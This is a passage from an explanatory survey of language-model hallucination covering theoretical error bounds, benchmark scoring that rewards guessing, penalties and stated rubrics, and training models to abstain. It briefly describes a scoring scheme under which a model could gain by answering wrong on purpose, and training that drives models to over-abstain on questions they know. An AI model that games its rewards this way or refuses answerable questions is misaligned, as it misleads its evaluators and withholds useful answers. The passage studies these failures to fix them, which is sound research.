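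A model can make more errors than a lower bound requires, and in this case Kalai and colleagues suspect the cause is a poor model, one unable to represent what the data contain. Their clearest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" to predict the next word. It can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases, so if the two prompts are equally common, it errs at least half the time. More data would not help, but a model that uses more of the preceding words would. Counting letters poses a similar problem. A model that receives DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K has no direct access to the individual letters, though DeepSeek-R1 gets the count right by spelling the word out first.

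### Experiments with singleton rates

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data whose singleton rate they could control. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained them on 10,000 film records sampled from a larger set, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. By repeating some records more than others, they varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100%. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0 to about 50%.

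Half is less than the 100% that a perfectly calibrated model would have to reach, but this doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns did not try to verify the inequality exactly. They found that the strength of the relationship varied with the type of model and data, so their results confirm its direction more than its size. Kalai and Vempala reviewed Miao and Kearns's paper for the journal that published it.

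They then deliberately made models less well calibrated by training more heavily on a small random part of the data. For some bigram models, double-counting 312 of 5,000 records halved the hallucination rate. They did the same with T5-Small, a small language model, using invented biographies with a singleton rate of 28%. Near the end of training, they showed the model 5% of the biographies ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while the model's accuracy on prompted questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed about the same.

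The timing of the repetition had an effect that the theory doesn't predict. For two sizes of GPT-2, extra repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%.

Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, which leaves less for guesses. This moves the fitted model towards the copier. They warn that the model might produce the repeated facts more often when it writes freely. They tracked hallucination, miscalibration, KL divergence and accuracy on prompts, none of which measures how varied the free output is. Some of the 40% improvement could therefore come from the model repeating itself more.

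### Errors without calibration

Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration lets a model avoid the errors that calibration forces only if the model also stops saying anything new. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Since the training data are all true, every hallucination is an innovation. When true statements are rare and the data give no clue to the unseen ones, nearly every innovation is also a hallucination.

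In the birthday world, suppose a model puts 18% of its probability on dates for the 20 absent people. On average, 364/365 of that probability will fall on false dates, however the model divides it. If the model spreads the probability widely, nearly all the dates it covers are wrong. If it picks one date for each person, it will get all 20 wrong about 95% of the time.

With fewer assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows, which left open whether enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds depend on the innovation rate, not the size of the training set, so more data helps only if the model then innovates less or the new data supply the facts it would have guessed.

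Das and Srivastava tested the idea on 2,350 short customer reviews, using models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. A person and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts they rejected closely followed the share that were new. But they were checking whether a text made sense, not whether it was true. The models that generated the texts were also tiny, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern extends to modern ones.

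### Covering a whole language without errors

The results so far concern how often a model errs. Other theorists require that errors eventually stop and study how much of the language a model can still produce. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, an adversary picks the language from a list that both players know. Their generator eventually stops erring but may cover little of the language. They left open whether a generator could both stop erring and cover the language broadly.

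Suppose, for example, that the strings are whole numbers. One language on the list contains all of them, and each other language j contains only the numbers from 1 to j and all the powers of two. A generator that outputs only new powers of two never errs, because they belong to every language, but it is about as informative as the abstainer.

To cover the language, the generator has to settle on one candidate. The adversary can reveal the numbers from 1 to 10 and more and more powers of two until the generator settles on language 10. It then reveals 11 and continues until the generator settles on language 11, and so on. The generator fails if it never settles on language 10 and that is the true language, but if it settles every time, it fails when the true language contains every number, because it keeps returning to a range that is too small.

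*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that the conflict is general. The training strings are random samples from a distribution that gives some probability to every string in an unknown language and none to any other. A generator is consistent if the chance that it can produce an invalid or already seen string goes to zero as the data grow. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every unseen valid string goes to one. For most lists of candidate languages, no generator in a large class, which includes models that predict the next word, can have both properties.

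Both become possible for any countable list if the training data also include strings marked as invalid. In the example, learning that 11 is invalid rules out the language of all numbers and every language larger than language 10. Pretraining has no examples marked as invalid, but Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training, where people or programs mark bad answers, may make both possible.

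Under their strict definition of breadth, a generator fails if it misses even one string forever. Kleinberg and Wei proposed a milder measure, which ranks a language's strings by preference and takes the share that the generator produces. By this measure, a generator can stop erring and still produce half the language. It can't guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal the other half first.

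That success depends on unlimited time. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) give every string a deadline based on its rank and credit the generator only for strings it produces in time. They construct a list of languages on which the share of strings produced on time can be zero for any generator that eventually stops erring, however generous the deadlines. Their proof uses nested languages like those in the number example. As long as the evidence fits language 10, a generator that avoids errors must stay almost entirely inside it. If the true language contains all the numbers, most deadlines have passed before the adversary reveals anything outside language 10.

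A generator can do much better if it keeps making errors at a rate that falls towards zero. It can then produce half of the language on time, provided the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. If the string of rank i is due by step i², the share of errors can shrink no faster than 1/√t, where t is the number of outputs so far. Ignoring constant factors, that means about 100 errors in the first 10,000 outputs and 1,000 in the first million.

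These results hold only in the limit, so they don't give an error rate for a real model. They also treat every output as a string inside or outside the language, so a model can't avoid guessing by answering "I don't know."

### Objections to the assumptions

All these theorems simplify, and their conclusions may depend on the simplifications. Kalai and colleagues expect that falsehoods in the training data would only add errors. This is plausible, because a model that fits such data reproduces the falsehoods and still has to guess about facts missing from the data. However, the theorem does not cover this case.

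Kalai and colleagues also assume that the set of plausible texts is finite. Otherwise the threshold 1/|E| would be zero, and no test could pick errors with equal probability. They make this assumption for simplicity, and it is a mild one. As Das and Srivastava note, a language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length, so it can produce only finitely many strings. The number of errors matters more, because if a question has one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| is at least 1 and Theorem 1 is vacuous. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, from which the trigram example follows.

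Assuming that facts are assigned at random is a stronger assumption, because many real facts have partial patterns. A person's name is some evidence of their nationality and age, and some people eat the same lunch every day. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by letting some unseen statements be more likely than others, which weakens the bound, and they expect models to hallucinate less where such patterns exist. In the birthday world, a clue that narrowed each absent birthday to ten dates would reduce the fitted model's error rate only from 18% to 16.2%. A clue that narrowed each to two dates would reduce the rate to 9%. Theorem 1 does not assume randomness, because any pattern the model has learned lowers m.

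Theorem 3 also assumes that users' questions cover the same topics, in the same proportions, as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and again expect more errors when it doesn't hold. But whether errors increase depends on how the questions differ from the training data. People who asked only about celebrities would see fewer errors than the bound implies, while people who asked about their neighbours would see more.

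Estimating the missing mass from the count of singletons requires independent samples, but developers routinely remove duplicates from their data. If they removed every repetition of a fact, every fact would be a singleton, and the count would no longer estimate the missing mass. In practice they remove repeated documents, so a well-known fact still appears in many different ones.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

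A 2024 article in *Scientific American* was headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating." Kalai and colleagues cite it as one of several claims that hallucination is inevitable, and they respond that this is true only of base models. Kalai and Vempala had already warned against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

The claim is trivially true in one sense, because language models commonly give every possible string some probability, so each falsehood will turn up eventually. But hallucinations are still rare if their total probability is small, as Kalai and Vempala observe. The theorems address the more useful question of how low the rate can go, but they limit it only for models with a small calibration gap or, in Das and Srivastava's case, for models that make new statements without any evidence for them.

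An assistant needs neither property. Replacing the fitted model's guesses with "I don't know" removes its errors but raises its calibration gap from 0 to 0.18. The copier, which recites its training text, has the same gap, so we can only distinguish it from an honest assistant by reading their answers.

The developer must find out which answers the model lacks. This is easy with the fitted model, because it spreads its probability over many dates only when the person is absent from the data. Real models don't separate the two cases as clearly, but Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity and the consistency of its answers carry information about whether those answers are right.

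Another argument that errors are inevitable comes from computational complexity. Some questions are too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key. A calibrated base model will sometimes decrypt the message incorrectly, but an assistant can validly reply "I don't know".

Search gives an assistant more facts but doesn't remove the need to abstain. Das and Srivastava treat retrieved documents as an addition to the training data. A model with search can still make claims that neither source supports, and then it is guessing. In the birthday world, a search that found 15 of the 20 absent birthdays would leave five people for whom the only safe answer is "I don't know". Whether an assistant gives that answer depends on its later training, and most tests developers use reward guessing instead.

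## Scoring factual questions: accuracy, penalties and stated rules

Counting right answers is the obvious fix for a score that rewards declining to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a model that declines every question gets 0, the lowest possible score. On the quiz about 100 birthdays, the lookup table gets 80% because it declines the 20 questions it can't answer.

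But accuracy has the opposite flaw. If the fitted model answers every question, it gets the same 80 right and has a 1 in 365 chance on each of its 20 guesses. Its expected accuracy is 80.05%, just above the lookup table's, although it gives about 20 false answers and the lookup table gives none.

### Why guessing always pays

Kalai and colleagues prove that any right-or-wrong grading has this effect. Their Observation 1 concerns a grader that gives 1 point for a correct response and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". The test-taker knows this rule but may be unsure which responses are correct. Whatever it believes, abstaining is never its best choice. The proof is short:

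1. The number of plausible responses is finite, and the grader accepts at least one of them.
2. If we add up the probabilities that the grader accepts each response, the total is therefore at least 1.
3. At least one response must then have a probability above zero, and this probability is its expected score.
4. An abstention has an expected score of exactly zero, so it loses to that response.

The best guess at an unknown birthday scores at least 1/365 of a point on average, and a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question scores a quarter of a point. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the advantage of guessing, because a guess still raises the expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

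The proof shows only what a test-taker should do to get a high score. Whether such tests keep real models guessing depends on how companies use the tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods by their effect on scores, so a method that replaces wrong guesses with "I don't know" looks useless, or harmful if it also removes a few right answers.

### Ten popular benchmarks

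Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards to find out how common this grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and BIG-Bench Hard use multiple choice or exact matching. MATH and Omni-MATH compare the final answer with a reference, and SWE-bench runs tests on a software patch. IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions, such as avoiding commas. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, mixes multiple choice with short answers.

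The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" can therefore earn some points, but probably fewer than a reply with a made-up fact.

The review covers prominent tests, not a random sample. One of the four leaderboards belongs to HELM, a framework with hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". One such test includes a description of two people running from a bombing, and when a model is asked which of them planted the bomb, the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

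Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Like accuracy, calibration error doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that has zero calibration error even though it answers every question wrongly, because it always states 0% confidence. A model that is always right but states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the worst possible calibration error.

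### Taking off points for wrong answers

Results on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much accuracy can leave out. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on it. The older o4-mini answers nearly every question, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declines about half. The table also gives each model's score per 100 questions when a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points.

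| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | L = 0 (accuracy) | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Abstainer | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the two models tie when 22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, which gives L ≈ 0.04. With any larger penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher.

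At a penalty of L = 1 point per wrong answer, however, a model that always abstains beats both. gpt-5-thinking-mini beats it only if the penalty is below 22/26, or about 0.85 points, and o4-mini only if the penalty is below 24/75, or 0.32 points.

The penalty also determines when a model should answer. Suppose its best answer has a probability r of being right. Answering earns r − L(1 − r) on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

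r > L/(1 + L) = t.

This confidence threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it.

In the birthday quiz, guessing about an absent person lowers the expected score if the penalty L for a wrong answer is above 1/364 of a point. The lookup table scores 80 at every L. If the fitted model always answers, it scores about 80 − 20L, which is 60 at L = 1, 20 at L = 3 and −100 at L = 9.

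The threshold also gives a simple formula for a model's score on a whole test:

score = share attempted × (accuracy on attempts − t)/(1 − t).

A model outscores one that always abstains only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above t. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that accuracy is 22/48, or 46%, below the 50% needed when L = 1.

Below the threshold, the formula's second factor is negative, so a model can raise its score simply by attempting fewer questions, even if it judges poorly which ones to attempt. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, applied penalties to the published SimpleQA results of eight older models. At L = 1, OpenAI's o1-preview was the best of them, with −5.4. At L = 2 it dropped to fifth with −53.5, and Claude 3 Sonnet came first with −32.9 because it declined three quarters of the test. Claude 3 Sonnet got only 5.7% of all the questions right, and only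 23% of those it attempted, compared with 47% of attempts for o1-preview. The abstainer beat all eight models at both penalties, so their order at L = 2 is little help in choosing between them.

### Rewarding abstention instead

A tester can create the same incentives without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability r of being right, answering earns r points on average and abstaining earns t, so the threshold is again t. Kalai and colleagues prefer this form because people find it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

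Subtracting t from these scores and dividing by 1 − t converts them back to penalties. A right answer then scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, which subtracts t but does not divide. For a threshold of 75%, the three versions compare as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
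| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Third version | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

All three rank models identically, but the scores give very different impressions. With a reward of 0.75 for abstaining, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 + 0.75 × 52 = 61 out of 100, which sounds respectable. Under the equivalent penalty it scores −56. A model that always abstains scores 75 with the reward and 0 with the penalty, and at a threshold of 90% the reward would give it 90 out of 100. A published score that rewards abstaining therefore needs the always-abstain score beside it. With a penalty, readers can compare a score with zero, provided they know that always abstaining earns zero.

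### Telling the model the rule

Testers have usually applied penalties after the fact, without stating them in the prompt. A model can then score poorly because it guesses too often or too rarely for the hidden penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which the question states how errors and abstentions count. Many human exams already work this way. India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics contests and earlier versions of the SAT have penalized wrong answers or given equivalent credit for blanks, and have said so in their instructions.

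When the scoring rule is stated, a single model can be the best at every penalty, because it can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. If the rule were hidden, only a model that is always right could do this.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time, to see which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In the simple method they chose, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then checks whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. In each cell of the table, the first score is for the model alone and the second is for the model with this check.

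| | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. For GPT-5, right answers fell from 49% to 42%, while wrong answers, the difference between the first two columns, fell from 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors.

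In the second column, all four models already score better with the check, so a penalty corrects the incentive even when the model isn't told about it. Stating the rule also lets the unaided models adapt, which raised Grok 4's score at L = 1 from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. Gemini 3 Pro gained only three points.

In the third column, L = 0, so under the stated rule the model should never abstain. The researchers therefore replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains in this column come from that choice rather than from abstaining, so a developer who has built a system for comparing two answers can also use it when wrong answers carry no penalty.

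At L = 3 and L = 9, all four unaided models scored below zero even though the prompt stated the rule. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The check still improved their scores at both penalties.

Kalai and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini again. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the prompt told both to guess freely, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's higher accuracy had come from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% of the questions, while its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right, so its earlier abstentions had withheld few correct answers from users.

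### Whether models follow the stated number

A model that abstains more after reading a rule may be reacting to the mention of abstaining and not to the threshold the rule states. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the two effects by varying the stated threshold and, separately, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The main test used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of training.

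At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise it.

Individual decisions were inconsistent too. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it shouldn't answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. Under the plain rule, an average of 13.5% of a model's decisions broke this pattern, and the maximum was 40%. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored below the abstainer.

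A model could fail this test because it can't estimate how likely its answers are to be right, so Moon also supplied that probability. The prompt gave the model its own answer, the chance that it was correct and the scoring rule, and the model had to choose whether to answer or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two models had to judge their own answers, the same rise in the threshold increased their abstention by only about three points.

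These are small models, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also varied the penalty in the prompt and reported that models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error was far larger than the reward for a right answer. A model that abstains often won't necessarily follow a stated threshold.

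Another option is to have a separate program make the comparison. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted its reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and had a program apply the threshold. Coverage, the share of questions answered, fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line. But the results depended on the questions used to set up the conversion. When those were trivia questions, the program let through too many answers on a different set, PopQA, and at a threshold of 75% it scored lower than answering nothing would have.

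### Objections to penalties

People who use a chatbot rarely say how sure they want it to be, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. Such questions could also test something that questions with a stated rule can't: whether a model, without being told, treats a mistake about a lift's load limit as worse than a wrong guess about an acronym. But testers would then have to agree on how bad each mistake is. Stating a rule avoids that dispute but tests a more artificial skill.

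The choice of L can also seem arbitrary, since a medical question and a pub quiz call for different penalties. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties so that readers can find the one that suits their use. This covers every case in which a right answer scores higher than an abstention and an abstention scores at least as high as an error, because any such set of three scores is equivalent to some threshold between 0 and 1. If the tester hasn't stated a rule, the same answers can be rescored at each penalty, but with an open rubric the tester has to run the model again each time.

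Large penalties magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If the key were wrong on 6.5% of a test, a model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5 at L = 0 but only 93.5 − 9 × 6.5 = 35 at L = 9. That 65-point loss is more than a real model might lose through its own mistakes.

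Sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstained is crude. A date that is one day off counts the same as one that is a century off, and "I would guess 3 May" must count as either an answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy", but they consider it better than scoring responses only as right or wrong, which leaves no category for "I don't know".

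Even sorting replies into the three categories can be difficult. For one model in Moon's study, a language model grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an explicit abstention in the first sentence counted 1%. At L = 3, changing a reply's label from "wrong" to "abstained" adds three points, so the choice of grader can change a score considerably.

### Penalties for systems that search

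Companies often connect a language model to a collection of documents, so that it retrieves relevant passages before answering. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial systems of this kind on 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA, three times each. The researchers didn't tell the systems about the penalty. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems, as they disclose.

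The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions. A system that answers only from its documents should decline these, so the researchers counted any answer to them as wrong, even if it was true. The scores are again per 100 questions.

| | Right | Abstained | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 92.5 | 90.4 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 91.6 | 87.5 | 79.3 | 58.8 |
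| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 84.0 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 64.5 |

Gemini has the highest accuracy, but OpenAI leads at every penalty, and CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at L = 9. When the systems answered, they were about equally accurate, at 97% to 98%. They differed mainly in how often they declined. When the documents lacked the answer, Gemini still answered 98% of the time, compared with 22% for OpenAI and 17% for CustomGPT.ai.

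The reversal in ranking at L = 9 depends on the special rule for those 18 questions. In 33 of its 54 attempts at them, Gemini gave a true answer that the rule counted as wrong. If those answers and CustomGPT.ai's six such answers had counted as right, Gemini would have scored about 70 at L = 9 and CustomGPT.ai about 67. Whether the rule is fair depends on what the system is used for. Someone looking up a public fact benefits from a true answer whatever its source, but a law firm asking about its own contracts needs the system to rely on those documents.

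With good sources, all three systems scored far above the 0 for abstaining on every question, so answering was better than abstaining even under a severe penalty. Without any documents, the same OpenAI model got 28.6% right and scored −193 at L = 4.

### Training with rewards for abstaining

If penalties make a good test, they might also make a good training signal. In reinforcement learning, developers can simply award points for abstaining.

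Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned b points, a value they varied. Answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the probability of being right is above (1 + b)/2.

| Points for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
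|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At 0.3 points, Granite, the weaker model, became the one that abstained, while Qwen kept answering and made far fewer errors. Whether Qwen's training was worthwhile depends on the penalty, L. Before training, when it had "I don't know" as an option, Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. At L = 1 it therefore scored 38, the same as after training with 0.3 points. At L = 3 it scored −17 before training and 17 after. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in these figures mean little.

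Granite could have scored higher than it did when it collapsed. When abstaining earned nothing, it still answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70% of those right, which is above the 65% threshold. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can make a model abstain too much. A common method has the model respond to each question several times and reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. In those groups, abstaining always scores above average, so the model learns to abstain more, including on questions it could have learned to answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

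Their remedy, KARL, rewards an abstention only if none of the model's responses to that question was right. In an early stage, they also train on part of the data with plain right-or-wrong rewards, so that the model first learns to answer what it can. They tested KARL on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 | L = 3 |
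|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −17 | −127 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0 | 13 | −75 |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23 | 0 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26 | −7 |

The best kind of training depends on the score used. Training with right-or-wrong rewards gives the highest accuracy, KARL scores best at L = 1, and training with fixed rewards scores best at L = 3, where it scores about the same as never answering.

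*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can collapse into abstaining even when it knows many of the answers. The paper's explanation is that a model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers this general tendency, and the model also stops answering questions it could get right.

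Once the model rarely answers, it has trouble recovering. If it answers with probability a, the training signal for changing that probability is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. Developers usually add a second training term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same factor weakens that term too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

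Che and colleagues confirmed this with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well, and within ten training steps its median probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to under 1%. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, the researchers removed the rewards for the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed, answering almost no questions for about 6,000 steps before it recovered. Ordinary training may be less prone to collapse, because the researchers deliberately mixed the questions so that answering everything would lose points, and the model chose between answering and refusing with its first word.

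They recommend not letting the model abstain during training. It must always answer and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns points for being right, plus 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This second part, known as the Brier score, is highest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. A program withholds answers whose confidence is below t, but only when people use the model.

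The points for being right are essential because the Brier score alone can reward deliberate mistakes. A model that is right 30% of the time and says so earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn a full point by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0% confidence. If a right answer earns two extra points, the honest model averages 1.39, more than the 1 point it would get by failing deliberately. Under this scheme, the 7-billion-parameter model ended up answering 98% of the questions, with an accuracy of 94%.

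Not every model learns to report useful confidence. Moon used a different method to train the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 to state its chance of being right. Two of three training runs produced a model that gave nearly every answer a 29% chance. A threshold of 75% rejected all of its answers, so it got the same score as the abstainer. Moon also trained OLMo 3 to decide whether to answer based on a threshold in the prompt. At 75%, it answered only 1% of the questions, but more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

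## Measuring when a model chooses to answer

Scoring a model with a fixed penalty for wrong answers measures it at one level of caution. The model may score badly at that level because it knows little, because it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or because it answers too readily. Testers can separate these causes by varying how cautious the model is and recording how its errors change.

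### Error at every level of coverage

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies systems that may decline to answer a question, an approach now often called selective prediction. One part of such a system produces an answer, and another decides whether to give it. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

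A system usually assigns a confidence to each answer and gives only the answers that reach a cut-off. Suppose a model answers ten questions. The table lists the answers from most to least confident, and each row shows the result of setting the cut-off just below that answer's confidence.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong, out of answers given | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
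| 98% | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | wrong | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 80% | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 70% | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 60% | right | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 45% | wrong | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 30% | right | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| 15% | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The risk–coverage curve plots the share of given answers that are wrong against coverage, the share of questions the model answers. At 50% coverage, the model answers five of ten questions and gets one wrong, so the error is 20%. At 100% coverage, the error is 30%. The curve is jagged with only ten answers, but thousands would smooth it.

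The abstainer has zero coverage, so the error rate among its answers is undefined. El-Yaniv and Wiener call rejecting everything a trivial way to avoid risk, and ask instead how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. Their strategy is to answer only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. In the birthday quiz, the lists of birthdays that fit the data all agree on 80 people and differ on the other 20, so this strategy produces the lookup table. They prove that when questions have two possible answers and the data contains no mistakes, no other strategy certain to avoid errors can have higher coverage. But for some kinds of rules, such as dividing points with a straight line, a system that must never err sometimes has to reject everything.

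Comparing models at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered, stops a developer from making a model look better by having it answer fewer questions. Suppose two models get the same ten questions. The first has a confidence cut-off of 88%, so it answers only three, all correctly, and its error rate is 0%. The second answers all ten and gets two wrong, so its error rate is 20%. The first model looks better, but its error rate is 30% when it answers all ten. A model that never answers can't be compared this way until someone makes it produce answers.

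Comparing methods at equal coverage matters less when one method has both higher coverage and lower error. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, researchers trained a separate program to decide which answers from an open model, Qwen3-14B, to release. On trivia questions, average coverage was 30.9% with this program, compared with 20.2% with a filter based on the model's own confidence. The error among released answers was also lower, at 14.5% compared with 23.0%, so the improvement can't be explained by the program withholding more answers.

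### The area under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual calculation, which averages the selective risk over all possible numbers of answers:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)/N,

where Rᵢ is the share of wrong answers among the i most confident. For the ten answers above, it is 15.3%, and lower is better.

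Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives too much weight to confident errors. If the most confident of ten answers is wrong, the selective risk is 100% at the first step, at least 50% at the second and at least 33% at the third. That mistake adds 29 percentage points to the area, while a mistake in the least confident answer adds one.

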